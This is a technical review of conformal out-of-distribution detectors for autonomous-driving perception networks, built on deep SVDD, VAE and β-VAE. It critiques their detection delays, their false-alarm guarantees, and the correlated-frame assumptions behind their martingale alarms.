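| Deep SVDD | 20 | – | 16 | 1 | 12.02 | 16 m |
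| Deep SVDD | 20 | – | 17 | 0 | 13.29 | 18 m |

Deep SVDD with a window of 20 was the quickest, at 0.6 to 0.7 seconds. Cai and Koutsoukos report a delay of under 20 frames, which is true for all but one setting.

The delays are not as bad as they look, because the rain increased gradually. Precipitation rose by 0.1 to 0.5 per frame, so 18 frames after passing 20 it had reached only 22 to 29. An image at 21 is hardly different from one at 19, so no detector could respond at once. A sudden downpour should set off the alarm sooner.

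Whether the alarm comes early enough depends on how quickly the car brakes in response. In the normal episode that Cai and Koutsoukos illustrate, the car slowed from 97 km/h to a standstill in seven seconds. If the rainy episode began the same way, the car was doing about 69 km/h when precipitation passed 20. An alarm 18 frames later would have come at 57 km/h, 36 metres from the obstacle. A backup system braking hard, at 8 m/s², would stop the car in 16 metres. A driver who took a second and a half to react would travel 24 metres before braking and would hit the obstacle.

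### Twelve minutes of normal driving

A monitor that flagged 1% of single frames would have raised about 150 false alarms in the 108 normal episodes. Cutting that to two or fewer without missing a shift is a real improvement. But the normal episodes lasted only about seven seconds each, less than 13 minutes of driving in total.

Even the settings with no false alarms in 108 episodes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false-alarm rate of up to 2.7% per episode, because a detector with that rate would still have about a 5% chance of raising none. That rate would produce about 14 false alarms in an hour of such episodes. The settings with two false alarms correspond to between nine and ten an hour. Similarly, zero misses in 92 episodes is compatible with a miss rate of up to 3.2%. Real driving could produce higher rates, because the episodes varied only in speed, starting distance and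 rain.

The way Cai and Koutsoukos chose the thresholds probably also inflates their results. They searched for settings with an average delay below 25 frames, apparently on the same 200 episodes that they report. This search needed rainy episodes, because normal episodes have no delay to measure. So although the scoring networks learned only from normal images, they fitted the alarm settings to the kind of rain in the test.

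One false alarm also shows that the p-values were far from independent. With a window of 20 and a threshold of 16, deep SVDD raises an alarm when the martingale exceeds $e^{16}$, or 8.9 million. If the p-values were independent and uniform, this would happen in at most one window in 8.9 million, but it happened in one of the 108 normal episodes, which contain roughly 15,000 windows in total. A p-value of zero cannot have been the cause, because it would have made the martingale infinite, and raising the threshold to 17 removed the alarm.

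In a second experiment, on a steering network, all 105 episodes with altered road markings raised alarms, though only 69 ended in a crash.

### Fifty milliseconds

Deep SVDD easily keeps up with the camera. On a desktop computer with an RTX 2080 graphics card, it took about 2.2 milliseconds per frame whatever the window length, because only the newest frame has to go through its network. The perception network took 3.9 milliseconds.

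The VAE detector took 19 milliseconds with five reconstructions, 37 with ten and 75 with twenty. With $N = 20$, it needs one and a half times the 50-millisecond sampling period, although Cai and Koutsoukos describe their execution times as much smaller than that period. If it processed every frame, it would fall half a second behind for each second of driving. The delays in the table are counts of frames and do not include this lag. On a newer computer in 2022, the time was still 65 milliseconds.

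The time grows in proportion to $N$, which suggests that the program makes the reconstructions one after another. Decoding them together on the graphics card would probably be faster. Even at $N = 10$, the monitor took almost ten times as long as the network it was monitoring, on a desktop machine running no other driving software.

### Adding the distance estimate, 2021

The plain VAE gives every pixel the same weight, although a badly reconstructed cloud doesn't affect the distance to the car ahead. In *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos (2021) tried to make the score depend on the perception task. They used a *regression VAE*, which both estimates the distance and reconstructs the image. Its prior over latent values depends on the estimated distance $c$, so $p(z|c)$ replaces $p(z)$. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled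 Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression* (2020) had introduced this model into conformal detection to catch images that an attacker has altered to mislead a network.

They also tested a score that adds up the pixels' squared errors after multiplying each by how much that pixel contributed to the distance estimate. A technique called layer-wise relevance propagation calculates these contributions by working backwards from the estimate.

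The researchers trained the model on 15,920 images with precipitation between 0 and 20 and used another 3,980 for calibration. Besides rain, they tested two other shifts. In one, they removed from the training data all images with the obstacle 15 to 45 metres away, then tested on the full range of distances. In the other, the car ahead was twice its usual size. The ranges in the table cover $N$ = 5, 10 and 20.

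| Outcome, out of 50 episodes | Plain score | Relevance-weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in normal driving | 0 | 3 to 4 |
| Missed: precipitation of 30 to 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Missed: distances absent from training | 11 to 14 | 2 to 3 |
| Missed: car ahead of double size | 0 | 0 |

The rain test was easier than the one in 2020 because it left out precipitation between 20 and 30. Weighting did not help on this test and produced false alarms in 6% to 8% of normal episodes. Cai and colleagues observed that the weighted score rises towards the end of an episode, when the car ahead fills more of the image and more pixels become relevant.

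Weighting helped a great deal with the missing distances. An image with a car 30 metres ahead looks much like the training images except in the small area the car occupies. An error there hardly changes a sum over the whole image, so the plain score missed about a quarter of the episodes, even though the distance estimates were badly wrong. Cai and colleagues nevertheless concluded that using the network's output had not significantly improved on methods that use only the input, and that they needed a different experiment to demonstrate a benefit.

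In *Variational Autoencoder for Classification and Regression for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos (2022) trained models on six of the ten handwritten digits and tested whether the other four could be detected as unfamiliar. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that an unfamiliar input scores higher than a normal one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The VAE from 2020 reached 0.723, and a version that takes the predicted digit into account reached 0.878. Both scored 1.000 on coloured backgrounds, which are closer to a change in the weather. In the experiment with unfamiliar digits, using several reconstructions instead of one raised the 2020 VAE from 0.704 to 0.723 and the newer model from 0.852 to 0.878, much smaller gains than the change of model produced.

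### Saliency maps and a real road, 2022

In their 2022 journal paper, Cai and Koutsoukos applied the same kind of weighting to the original two detectors. They used two faster techniques for producing *saliency maps*, which mark the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. The map weights the pixel errors for the VAE, while for deep SVDD it masks the image before it enters the network. They hoped to make the detectors less sensitive to things like the speed-limit sign.

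The maps made little difference to false alarms on the 200 braking episodes. Across six settings, the VAE's total fell from four to three and deep SVDD's rose from four to five. The VAE's alarms came 3.5 to 4.7 frames later, during which the car travels about six metres at its initial speed, while deep SVDD's came about one frame later. Cai and Koutsoukos consider the extra delay appropriate because light rain just above the limit barely affects the distance estimate. They illustrate this with one episode and do not measure how closely alarms and errors coincide. The results for the detectors without maps are identical to those of 2020 wherever the settings are the same, so they do not independently confirm the earlier results.

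The real driving data were new and came from the Ford Multi-AV Seasonal Dataset, which contains recordings from test vehicles in different seasons. The recordings used here had seven frames a second, and the perception network estimated changes in the car's heading. The networks were trained on 3,556 images from one drive in cloudy weather, on a motorway with overpasses and bridges, and another 889 images were used for calibration. The test used 50 normal episodes and 50 from a sunny drive through a residential area, each 20 seconds long.

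Neither detector raised a false alarm at the reported settings. The VAE missed one of the 50 shifted episodes at two of its settings, and deep SVDD missed one at a single setting. Without saliency maps, the average delay was 10 to 14 frames, or 1.4 to 1.9 seconds. The 50 normal episodes total 17 minutes, so the absence of false alarms is still consistent with a rate of about ten an hour. Cai and Koutsoukos do not say which recording these episodes come from, and their 7,000 frames outnumber the 4,445 training and calibration images combined. If some of the frames were also training images, low scores on them would prove little. The VAE detector does badly in later comparisons on other driving data.

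The thresholds did not carry over from the simulator. With a window of ten frames, deep SVDD needed a threshold of 12 to 14 in CARLA but only 4 or 5 on the Ford data. These thresholds apply to the logarithm of the martingale, so they correspond to martingale values of at least 160,000 in CARLA and at most 150 on the Ford data. If the p-values on normal driving behaved as the theory assumes, the same threshold would give the same protection against false alarms in both settings. Instead, engineers would have to retune the alarm for each new setting.

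The Ford results also do not show that the detectors respond to weather. The sky changed from cloudy to sunny, but the scene also changed from a motorway to houses, trees and parked cars, so a detector that reacted only to the houses could have achieved the same score.

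## Telling rain from brightness, 2021

In 2021 Ramakrishna and colleagues, at Vanderbilt and at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, designed a detector meant to identify the cause of an alarm as well as raise it, which neither of Cai and Koutsoukos's detectors could do. It uses the same p-values, martingale and CUSUM as those detectors, but takes its scores from the autoencoder's latent variables, some of which respond more to rain and others more to brightness.

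The right response to an OoD alarm depends on its cause. Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran (2022), in *Out of Distribution Reasoning by Weakly-Supervised Disentangled Logic Variational Autoencoder*, give the example of a driving network trained only in dry cities. A country road and a rain shower are both OoD for this network. On the country road, the car should return control to the driver if nobody has analysed the hazards there. In rain, surprising an inattentive driver may be more dangerous than switching to a more cautious network that accounts for the slippery surface.

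Engineers could train a separate detector for each feature they care about, but each detector needs additional memory. Ramakrishna and colleagues project that a chain of VAE detectors would need 136.8 gigabytes for the 38 labels in nuScenes, a collection of real driving recordings. They project 10.96 gigabytes for their own design, which uses one network for all features.

### Grouping the training drives

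The training set consists of eight simulated drives in CARLA with 750 images each. Precipitation and brightness both range from 0 to 50%. Three of the drives differ mainly in precipitation, at 5, 40 and 50%, and form the rain group. Another three, at 9, 25 and 40% brightness, form the brightness group. The last two have no rain and no added brightness. Sorting drives this way requires a label for every feature, which a simulator provides automatically.

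The researchers set aside 2,000 of the 6,000 images for calibration, but their procedure for choosing the network, as printed, trains every candidate on all 6,000. The false-alarm bound then no longer holds exactly.

### Beta and disentanglement

The network is a *β-VAE*, a variational autoencoder whose training objective multiplies the Kullback–Leibler penalty by a number β. When β = 1, it is an ordinary VAE. With a larger β, the network keeps only the information that most helps reconstruction, and it tends to store independent features in separate variables. If β is too large, the variables retain hardly any information about the image.

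A latent space is *disentangled* when each variable responds to one feature and ignores the rest. In a perfectly disentangled network, an increase in rain would move the rain variable and leave the brightness variable where it was. Ramakrishna and colleagues aim for partial disentanglement, in which a few variables hold most of the information about the features. They measure it by the *mutual information gap*,

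$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F}\frac{I_1(f) - I_2(f)}{H(f)}.$$

Here $H(f)$ is the entropy of feature $f$, meaning the uncertainty about its value. $I_1(f)$ is how much the most informative latent variable reduces that uncertainty, and $I_2(f)$ is the same for the second most informative. The gap is 1 if, for each feature, one latent variable completely determines its value and the others carry no information about it.

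A 14-hour automated search over β and the number of variables selected β = 1.4 with 30 variables. This gave the largest gap the search found, 0.0018. On average, the best variable for a feature was ahead of the second best by less than 0.2% of the feature's entropy, so by the researchers' own measure the network had hardly separated rain from brightness.

### Choosing the variables

To find the variables that respond to rain, the researchers compute each variable's divergence from a standard normal for every frame in the rain group. They average the frame-to-frame change in this divergence over each drive, then select the variables whose averages vary most between drives. They do the same for brightness. The table gives the variances for the top four variables in each group.

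| Latent variable | Variance across rain drives | Variance across brightness drives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 20 | – | 0.07 |
| 29 | 0.02 | – |

Variable 2 indicates rain and variable 25 indicates brightness, while the overall detector uses all five variables. Variable 25 is a reasonable choice, but variable 2 varied almost as much across the brightness drives as across the rain drives. Each variance was also calculated from only three drives.

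The selection rule also oddly favours variables that fluctuate more in some drives than in others. A variable that moved to a new level in heavy rain and stayed there would be ideal for detecting rain, but the rule would not select it because it would barely change from frame to frame.

### From variables to three alarms

Each new frame's nonconformity score is the average divergence of the selected variables from a standard normal. For a variable with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the divergence is

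$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - \ln \sigma^2 - 1\right).$$

The detector no longer needs the decoder, so it avoids the slow repeated reconstructions of the 2020 VAE. But its score depends on the square of the mean, so a shift that moves a variable's mean from 2 to −2 leaves the score unchanged. Thick fog could get a low reconstruction error, and it could get a low score here too if the encoder's output for it is close to a standard normal distribution. The researchers did not test fog.

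The program ranks the score against the 2,000 calibration scores to get a p-value, again without the "+1". It then computes the mixture martingale over the last 20 p-values, assuming that frames so close together are exchangeable, and CUSUM accumulates the logarithm of the martingale. The program runs three of these calculations in parallel, using all five variables to decide whether the frame is OoD, variable 2 for rain, and variable 25 for brightness.

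The overall detector has a CUSUM allowance of 14 and a threshold of 100. If all 20 p-values in a window are equal, they must be below about 0.06 for the total to rise. The rain and brightness alarms are stricter, with an allowance of 18 and a threshold of 130, so their p-values must be below about 0.044. Ramakrishna and colleagues chose these numbers by trial and error, based on the false alarms in several runs.

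### Five test drives

Each test drive lasted 20 seconds, or 260 frames at 13 frames a second. In four of them, conditions changed abruptly after two seconds. The table shows which alarms went off in the drives the researchers illustrate.

| Test drive | Change | Overall alarm | Rain alarm | Brightness alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | No | No | No |
| Rain | Precipitation from 40 to 60% | Yes | Yes | No |
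| Brightness | Brightness from 25 to 60% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Both | Precipitation from 50 to 75%, brightness from 40 to 60% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New road | Road segment absent from training | Yes | No | No |

The detector identified the cause correctly in all of these runs. On the new road it raised the overall alarm but neither feature alarm, which correctly suggests that something other than rain or brightness had changed. The brightness test covers only an increase, so it does not show how the detector would respond to darkness.

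The average delay was 12.6 frames, or just under a second. Deep SVDD needed 11 frames on the same drives and the older VAE detector 13, so the new detector added attribution without much extra delay. But the car was moving at 0.5 metres per second, about a third of walking pace. It covered 48 centimetres during the delay and ten metres in the entire test drive. At 95 km/h, it would travel 26 metres during the same delay. Because the car moved so slowly, consecutive frames were also less than four centimetres apart and must have been nearly identical.

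Ramakrishna and colleagues summarise accuracy with the *F1 score*, the harmonic mean of *precision* (the share of flagged frames that are shifted) and *recall* (the share of shifted frames that the detector flags). The detector reached an F1 score of 96.98% on the normal drive, the drive with both shifts, and the new road. An ordinary VAE with β = 1 and five selected variables did almost as well, with 95.83%.

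The two networks differed more in *minimum sensitivity*, the detector's result on whichever feature it handles worse. The β-VAE reached 96% and the ordinary VAE 63%. This is the best evidence that choosing β by the mutual information gap was worthwhile, even though the gap was tiny.

It is unclear what the 96% measures, because Ramakrishna and colleagues swap the formulas for precision and recall. The error is also in the journal version of April 2022. It does not affect the F1 score, which treats the two symmetrically, but it does affect minimum sensitivity, which depends on recall alone. If they used the printed formula, the 96% is precision. The delay also suggests this, because an alarm that comes 12.6 frames late in a drive with 234 shifted frames can have a recall of at most 94.6%. If the 96% is precision, it is less impressive than it sounds, because a detector that flagged every frame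 would score 90% on these drives.

None of these figures gives a useful false-alarm rate, because the only fully normal drive lasted 20 seconds. Even twenty runs of it would total less than seven minutes.

### Forty-six per cent on the new road

Over twenty runs on the new road, the attribution had a precision of only 46%, although the illustrated run looks flawless. Ramakrishna and colleagues compared the attribution with deep SVDD and VAE detectors trained separately on rain and on brightness, which had a precision of roughly 1%. They say false alarms caused the low figure, which suggests that they mean precision in the usual sense here, despite the swapped formula.

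The gap between 46% and 1% exaggerates the advantage. A detector trained on the rain drives flags any image that looks unfamiliar, including one of an unfamiliar building, and by design it cannot signal that rain was not the reason. The comparison shows this limitation, but it doesn't show that 46% is good enough to act on. A car that chose its response by the named cause would often choose wrongly on an unfamiliar road.

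### Three milliseconds to spare

The detector averaged 74 milliseconds per frame on a single processor core, which the researchers used to imitate a small on-board computer. At 13 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 77 milliseconds, so the detector kept up with three milliseconds to spare. It would fall behind a camera running at 20 frames a second. Deep SVDD took 41 milliseconds per frame and the older VAE detector took 53. The new detector and both feature alarms together used 2.7 gigabytes of memory, compared with 6.4 for a pair of deep SVDD networks.

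Inefficient code probably accounts for much of the 74 milliseconds. In the network with β = 1, the detector took 379 milliseconds with all 30 variables and 75 with five. The encoder does the same work in both cases, so each additional variable added about 12 milliseconds, which is long for a formula with a few arithmetic operations.

### Switching to the autopilot

The overall alarm in these tests triggers a change of controller. This arrangement is called the *Simplex architecture*. It pairs a high-performance controller that engineers can't guarantee with a simpler one they trust, and a monitor switches between them. Engineers originally used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), they have to design a new switching rule for each application.

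The high-performance controller in this experiment was DAVE-II, an NVIDIA network that steers directly from camera images. When the detector flagged a frame, CARLA's built-in autopilot took over the steering. The autopilot navigates by information stored in the simulator instead of camera images, so rain does not affect it. A real car has no equivalent. Ramakrishna and colleagues suggest a backup that steers by radar or lidar, but they did not build one. The experiment shows that an alarm can trigger a switch in time at 0.5 metres per second, but it did not test whether a real backup would drive any better in the rain.

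The switch to the autopilot also did not depend on whether the cause was identified as rain, brightness or a new road, so the experiment did not test the main use of identifying the cause.

Switching abruptly is also risky because the two controllers may be steering differently at that moment. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes a weighted mixture of their outputs, with weights that the system learns by trial and error. Another part of Ramakrishna and colleagues' program could help determine when to switch back. It applies CUSUM to a 20-frame moving average of the raw scores, without p-values, to find sudden changes in either direction. In a 50-second drive where the brightness rose at 9.5 seconds and returned to normal at 29.5 seconds, it detected both changes.

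### Real images from Singapore

The researchers also tried the detector on nuImages, a set of 93,000 real photographs derived from nuScenes. They trained it on four drives with both traffic and pedestrians and tested it on a drive where one or the other was missing. The detector flagged 65 of the 70 frames. It missed the first five, which span two and a half seconds at two images a second, because the window takes time to fill with unusual frames.

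This test provides almost no evidence about weather, because the researchers picked sunny drives and looked only for changes in traffic and pedestrians. The normal test drive had 30 images and the martingale used a window of 30, so the detector processed exactly one full window of normal driving. The alarm settings from the simulator again failed to carry over, and the CUSUM threshold dropped from 100 to 10.

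The attribution is doubtful too. The pedestrian alarm was on for all but the first nine frames, and the traffic alarm stayed silent. That would be right if only the pedestrians were missing. Ramakrishna and colleagues first describe the traffic as mostly within the training range, but later explain the silent alarm by saying there was mostly no traffic. All the training drives had traffic, so its absence should have set off the traffic alarm.

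An earlier experiment by members of the same group tested lighting more directly. Sundar, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Multi-Label Datasets using Latent Space of β-VAE*, trained a β-VAE on 1,000 daytime images from nuScenes and judged each frame separately by the divergence of one latent variable. The detector flagged 95% of 100 night images and 1% of 100 daytime images. The night result is encouraging, but the 1% is not a credible per-frame false-alarm rate, because the threshold was the 75th percentile of the training scores and a quarter of the daytime training images exceeded it. The 100 daytime test images apparently came from a single drive, which must have been unusually easy.

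### Labels for rain

Choosing a better β does not remove the need for labels. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that disentanglement from unlabelled data is impossible without built-in assumptions about both the model and the data. Even with labels, the features have to vary separately. Rain can increase in the simulator while the light stays the same, but on real roads it usually comes with dark clouds, wet asphalt and other cars' headlights.

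*On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) reports an experiment with 4,260 models in which existing methods failed to separate features that occurred together. A small number of labels was enough to correct this afterwards. When a variable that responds to two correlated features raises the alarm, Ramakrishna and colleagues attribute the alarm to both. This avoids an unfounded choice between the features, but it leaves unclear which one caused the alarm.

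The 2021 method failed in this way when Rahiminasab and colleagues, two of whom had helped to develop it, tested it again in CARLA. They used training images from two towns with light and moderate rain. The method selected latent variable 125 as the indicator for both rain and town, so an alarm from it could indicate either. They attribute the failure to the method's training the network before looking for a variable that matches each feature.

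They proposed assigning variables to features before training. The training objective penalises the network if variable 3 fails to respond to rain, if variable 6 fails to respond to the town, or if other variables respond instead. On single frames, this network reached an AUROC of 0.98 for rain and 0.89 for an unfamiliar town. The method needs groups of images that differ in only one feature, such as the same town in light and in moderate rain. *Interpretable Latent Space for Meteorological Out-of-Distribution Detection via Weak Supervision* (2024) extends the idea to darkness, excess light and rain, with one variable that rises steadily with the intensity of each condition. It finds that labels for a quarter of the training images are enough.

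Engineers with such labels could also train a network to estimate the weather directly. *Physically Interpretable* (2024) does this by predicting a range of likely values for physical weather parameters. Both methods need data recorded in rain. A manufacturer with only dry daytime drives cannot form a rain group, so the 2021 detector would have no rain variable. The detector might still raise an alarm in the first downpour, but it would be the same general alarm it raised on the new road.

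## Where correlated frames break the guarantee

Cai and Koutsoukos claim a "well-calibrated false alarm rate" in the abstract of their 2020 paper. Kaur and colleagues later credited Cai and Koutsoukos's VAE detector, and the β-VAE detector of Ramakrishna and colleagues, with guarantees on false detections. The theorem behind these claims covers only the rule that flags a frame when its p-value is below ε. Both detectors instead raise alarms by multiplying p-values from several frames or several reconstructions and comparing the result with a threshold found by trial. Each of these steps needs assumptions beyond those of the one-frame theorem, and the damage from a failed assumption ranges from negligible to severe.

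### Ten copies of one card

Cai and Koutsoukos concede that camera frames are correlated and that over a long sequence the martingale would keep growing even in normal driving. They therefore use a short window, in which frames differ mainly by noise and should be nearly exchangeable. Ramakrishna and colleagues adopt this argument and say that the right window length depends on the car's speed.

The argument shows that the frames in a window are exchangeable with each other, but the proof also requires them to be exchangeable with the calibration frames. Swapping a window frame with a calibration frame must not change the joint distribution. Suppose someone draws one card from a shuffled deck and photocopies it ten times. The copies are exchangeable with each other, but they are not ten draws from the deck. They will all be aces one time in 13, whereas ten cards dealt from the deck can never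 all be aces, because it has only four.

A video frame's score is roughly the sum of noise and a part that depends on the scene, such as the lorry ahead or the light. The scene part barely changes over half a second, so the ten frames in that window are exchangeable with each other, but the calibration frames come from many different scenes. If the current scene scores high, all ten p-values are small, and the martingale multiplies them as if they came from ten separate unusual scenes. A shorter window makes the frames more alike, which supports the exchangeability assumption but leaves even less independent evidence in each frame.

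Even a weak correlation between frames can cause many more false alarms. Suppose the monitor averages ten bell-curve scores, with a threshold that gives one false alarm an hour if the frames are independent. If each pair of scores has a correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average rises from 1/10 to $(1+9\rho)/10$. About 85 windows an hour then exceed the threshold when $\rho = 0.1$, and about 2,700 when $\rho = 0.5$.

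So the correlation of 0.1 that Cai and Koutsoukos treated as low enough in 2022 is not negligible. Their measurement may also have missed the most harmful part. The usual formula for correlation over time first subtracts the sequence's own mean. If they used it, they would have removed an effect that lasts for the whole drive, although that effect would still push every score in the drive above the calibration scores.

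### Few drives behind many frames

Correlation within the calibration set can break even the one-frame rule. Under the rank argument, the new frame is equally likely to take any of $n+1$ ranks. Suppose, however, that the 2,040 calibration frames came from only 15 drives, and that all the frames in a drive had nearly the same score. The new frame would then be compared with effectively 15 distinct scores. A frame from a new but normal drive would outscore all of them with probability 1/16, so a p-value of 1/2,041 would occur in about 6% of normal drives.

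The braking experiment may have had about that many calibration drives. Its episodes lasted around 140 frames, so 2,040 images amount to about 15 episodes if the researchers kept every frame. Real scores vary within an episode as the car approaches the obstacle, so the true error is probably smaller than in this extreme case.

Cai and Koutsoukos recognise that their training images are correlated and recommend shuffling them all before splitting them into a proper training set and a calibration set. Shuffling can make the problem worse, because if a drive contributes to both sets, the training set will include images recorded a fraction of a second before or after a calibration frame. The scoring network has then trained on images nearly identical to the calibration frames and gives those frames low scores, so an ordinary frame from a new drive looks strange by comparison.

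Engineers can prevent this by assigning whole drives to one set or the other. Kaur and colleagues do this, and they also include only one window from each drive in a calibration set, so that the windows in the set are independent. However, this makes the p-values very coarse. With 13 calibration drives, the smallest possible p-value is 1/14, or 7.1%, so no single p-value can trigger an alarm at the 5% level.

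### Ten reconstructions, one frame

The VAE detector has the same problem within a single frame. In 2020 Cai and Koutsoukos treated the p-values of a frame's reconstructions as independent and uniform. They withdrew this assumption in 2022, because the reconstructions all depend on the same input and do not come from the calibration distribution. They kept the detector because a normal frame should have large p-values anyway. They do not quantify the error, but it is easy to derive for the extreme case.

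Each p-value is valid by itself. The detector scores every calibration frame with one random reconstruction and makes each reconstruction of the new frame in the same way. If the new frame is normal and exchangeable with the calibration frames, each p-value is therefore uniform, apart from the small steps between ranks. Now suppose the ten reconstructions are so alike that all ten p-values equal the same number $p$. The mixture martingale becomes

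$$M(p) = \int_0^1 e^{10}\,p^{10(e-1)}\,de,$$

which gets larger as $p$ gets smaller. At $p = 0.05$ it is about 2,100. Since 5% of normal frames have a $p$ of 0.05 or less, 5% of normal frames push the martingale to 2,100 or higher. With independent p-values, at most 1 frame in 2,100 could do so. The false-alarm rate is about a hundred times the bound.

| Threshold for the martingale | Highest rate with independent p-values | Rate with ten equal p-values |
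|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 9 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 12 |
| 2,100 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 20 |
| 180 million | 1 in 180 million | 1 in 100 |

Raising the threshold for $M$ hardly helps, because when all the p-values are equal, it is equivalent to a threshold for $p$, and the detector again relies on a single p-value for each frame. The bet is also far from fair. With 2,040 calibration images, the expected capital after ten equal p-values is about $4 \times 10^{15}$, whereas a fair bet would keep it at 1.

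The settings that Cai and Koutsoukos chose suggest that the real p-values are closer to equal than to independent. Their CUSUM total rises only when $\log M$ exceeds an allowance, which they set to 5 with five reconstructions and to 16 or 18 with twenty. If the p-values were independent, the bound on false alarms at a given $M$ would be the same for any number of reconstructions, so there would be little reason to raise the allowance. If the p-values are equal, $\log M$ grows with the number of reconstructions, and all the chosen allowances correspond to a $p$ between about 0.03 and 0.07. This evidence is indirect, because Cai and Koutsoukos also chose the settings to detect rain quickly, but it fits the result on unfamiliar digits, where several reconstructions did only slightly better than one.

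The proof by Kaur and colleagues has the same weakness. Their detector applies random changes to a window, such as reversing the order of its frames, and computes a p-value for each change. It combines the p-values by Fisher's method, which requires them to be independent. The proof treats them as independent because the detector picks the changes independently, but all the p-values come from the same window. If 20 of them were equal, Fisher's method with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% would flag 25% of normal windows.

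In practice the error may be small. Kaur and colleagues measured the false-alarm rate on real driving videos with five p-values per window. They used 34 drives for calibration and 14 for testing, and repeated the random split five times. On average, the false-alarm rate matched the nominal level at every setting from 5% to 50%. If the five p-values in each window had been equal, the rate at the 5% level would have been 16%. The researchers did not test levels below 5%, and a false-alarm rate of 5% per window is still far too high for a car.

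### One calibration set for every frame

Even if every new frame came from a different scene, the shared calibration set would make the p-values slightly dependent. Bates and colleagues prove that some procedures remain valid under this form of dependence, including the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which picks outliers from a batch while limiting the expected share of false ones. Fisher's method and other tests that multiply p-values do not remain valid.

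The effect is small over a short window. With ten frames and 2,040 calibration images, Fisher's method at a nominal 1% has a false-alarm rate of about 1.02%, according to Bates and colleagues' large-sample approximation. With 127 calibration images, the rate is about 1.3%.

The effect is large over a long drive. In an example with three times as many new frames as calibration frames, a nominal 5% false-alarm rate becomes 20.5% on average, and at least 71.7% for manufacturers whose calibration sets are in the unluckiest tenth.

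One repair is to raise the threshold. Fisher's method sums $-2\log p$ over $m$ frames. This gives about $2m$ on normal data, and the method raises an alarm when the sum exceeds $2m$ by some margin. The corrected formula in *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* amounts to multiplying this margin by $\sqrt{1+m/n}$, where $n$ is the number of calibration images. With 2,040 calibration images, the margin grows by 0.25 per cent for ten frames. For an hour of 72,000 frames it grows sixfold, so fog must raise the sum six times as far above $2m$ to trigger an alarm.

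The other repair, from Bates and colleagues, adjusts the p-values so that they are valid for at least a chosen share of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration points and a share of 90%, the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. Once the calibration set is fixed, independent frames have independent adjusted p-values, so a martingale could run for a whole drive and Ville's inequality would hold for at least 90% of calibration sets. But both repairs assume that new frames are independent, so neither corrects the much larger error from consecutive frames of the same scene.

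Kaur and colleagues acknowledge in their proof that inputs share a calibration set. They say a guarantee for a sequence would need an independent calibration set for every input, which they call computationally inefficient for real-time use. They keep a fixed set and expect the average false-alarm rate to be close to the nominal level or even above it. Collecting the data would be harder than the computation, because even with only 99 frames per set, one hour at 20 frames a second would require 7.1 million independent calibration frames.

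### A new bet at every frame

Restarting the bet every ten frames already meant that Ville's inequality applied only to each window separately. The sliding window of Cai and Koutsoukos restarts the bet at every frame, so an hour of driving contains 72,000 bets. If the p-values are independent and uniform, each bet has a probability of at most $1/C$ of ending with a capital of $C$ or more.

The union bound adds up the probabilities of a false alarm in each window, so the probability of at least one false alarm over $K$ windows is at most $K/C$. With $C = 100$, the bound for an hour of driving is 720, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. For the bound to guarantee a probability of at most 1% per hour, the threshold $C$ has to be 7.2 million, or 15.8 on the logarithmic scale that the driving detectors use.

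Raising the threshold from 100 to 7.2 million reduces the alarm's sensitivity less than it seems, because the evidence from small p-values multiplies quickly. Ten equal p-values are enough to reach the higher threshold if each is about 0.015, and the lower one if each is about 0.083. A fog bank that gave every frame a p-value below 0.01 would still set off the alarm. A haze that gave every frame a p-value of 0.05 would exceed only the lower threshold, unless the window were longer.

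Correlation within the windows probably caused the false alarm that deep SVDD raised in the braking simulation with a window of 20 and a logarithmic threshold of 16. The restarts cannot explain it, because the union bound holds even when windows overlap or depend on each other, and at that threshold it allows a false-alarm probability of at most 0.8% per hour.

If all twenty frames in a window were identical, about 5% of normal windows would exceed that threshold, which should have produced false alarms in at least five of the 108 normal episodes. Only one false alarm occurred, which suggests that the real frames were somewhere between identical and independent. The comparison is rough because Cai and Koutsoukos apparently chose the threshold on the same episodes.

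The thresholds of 4 and 5 that Cai and Koutsoukos used on the Ford recordings were too low to give a useful guarantee. An hour of those recordings has about 25,200 windows. Even if the frames were independent, the theory would allow an average of 460 windows to exceed a threshold of 4, or 170 to exceed a threshold of 5.

### Settings found by search

None of these alarm rules includes the level ε from the conformal theorem, so an engineer who wants a false-alarm rate of 1% has no parameter to set to that value. The conformal step puts the scores on a common scale, and the settings the designers choose through tuning determine how often the alarm goes off.

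Cai and Koutsoukos reply that designers could choose the settings from normal data alone, as with other unsupervised detectors, and that adding some OoD drives improves them. This is reasonable engineering, but engineers then have to measure the false-alarm rate on new normal drives that weren't used to choose the settings, because some of the many settings tried are likely to do well by luck on the drives that were. If a detector with fixed settings raises no alarm in 299 independent normal drives, engineers can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below 1% per drive. This test would also work for a detector that doesn't use conformal prediction.

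### Half of all night frames

Even a correct false alarm rate is an average over all normal driving, so the false alarms can all fall at night. If 2% of the calibration frames show night-time roads and always score higher than the rest, a detector set to a 1% false alarm rate can flag half of all night frames.

Pooling frames makes this much worse. Tunnels end after a minute or so, but a night drive is dark throughout, so every p-value in the window is about 0.02 or less. The mixture martingale treats these p-values as independent, although the frames all share the same darkness, and ten of them push it above a million. A window detector with a threshold below a million would sound continuously at night, even though night driving is part of its normal data.

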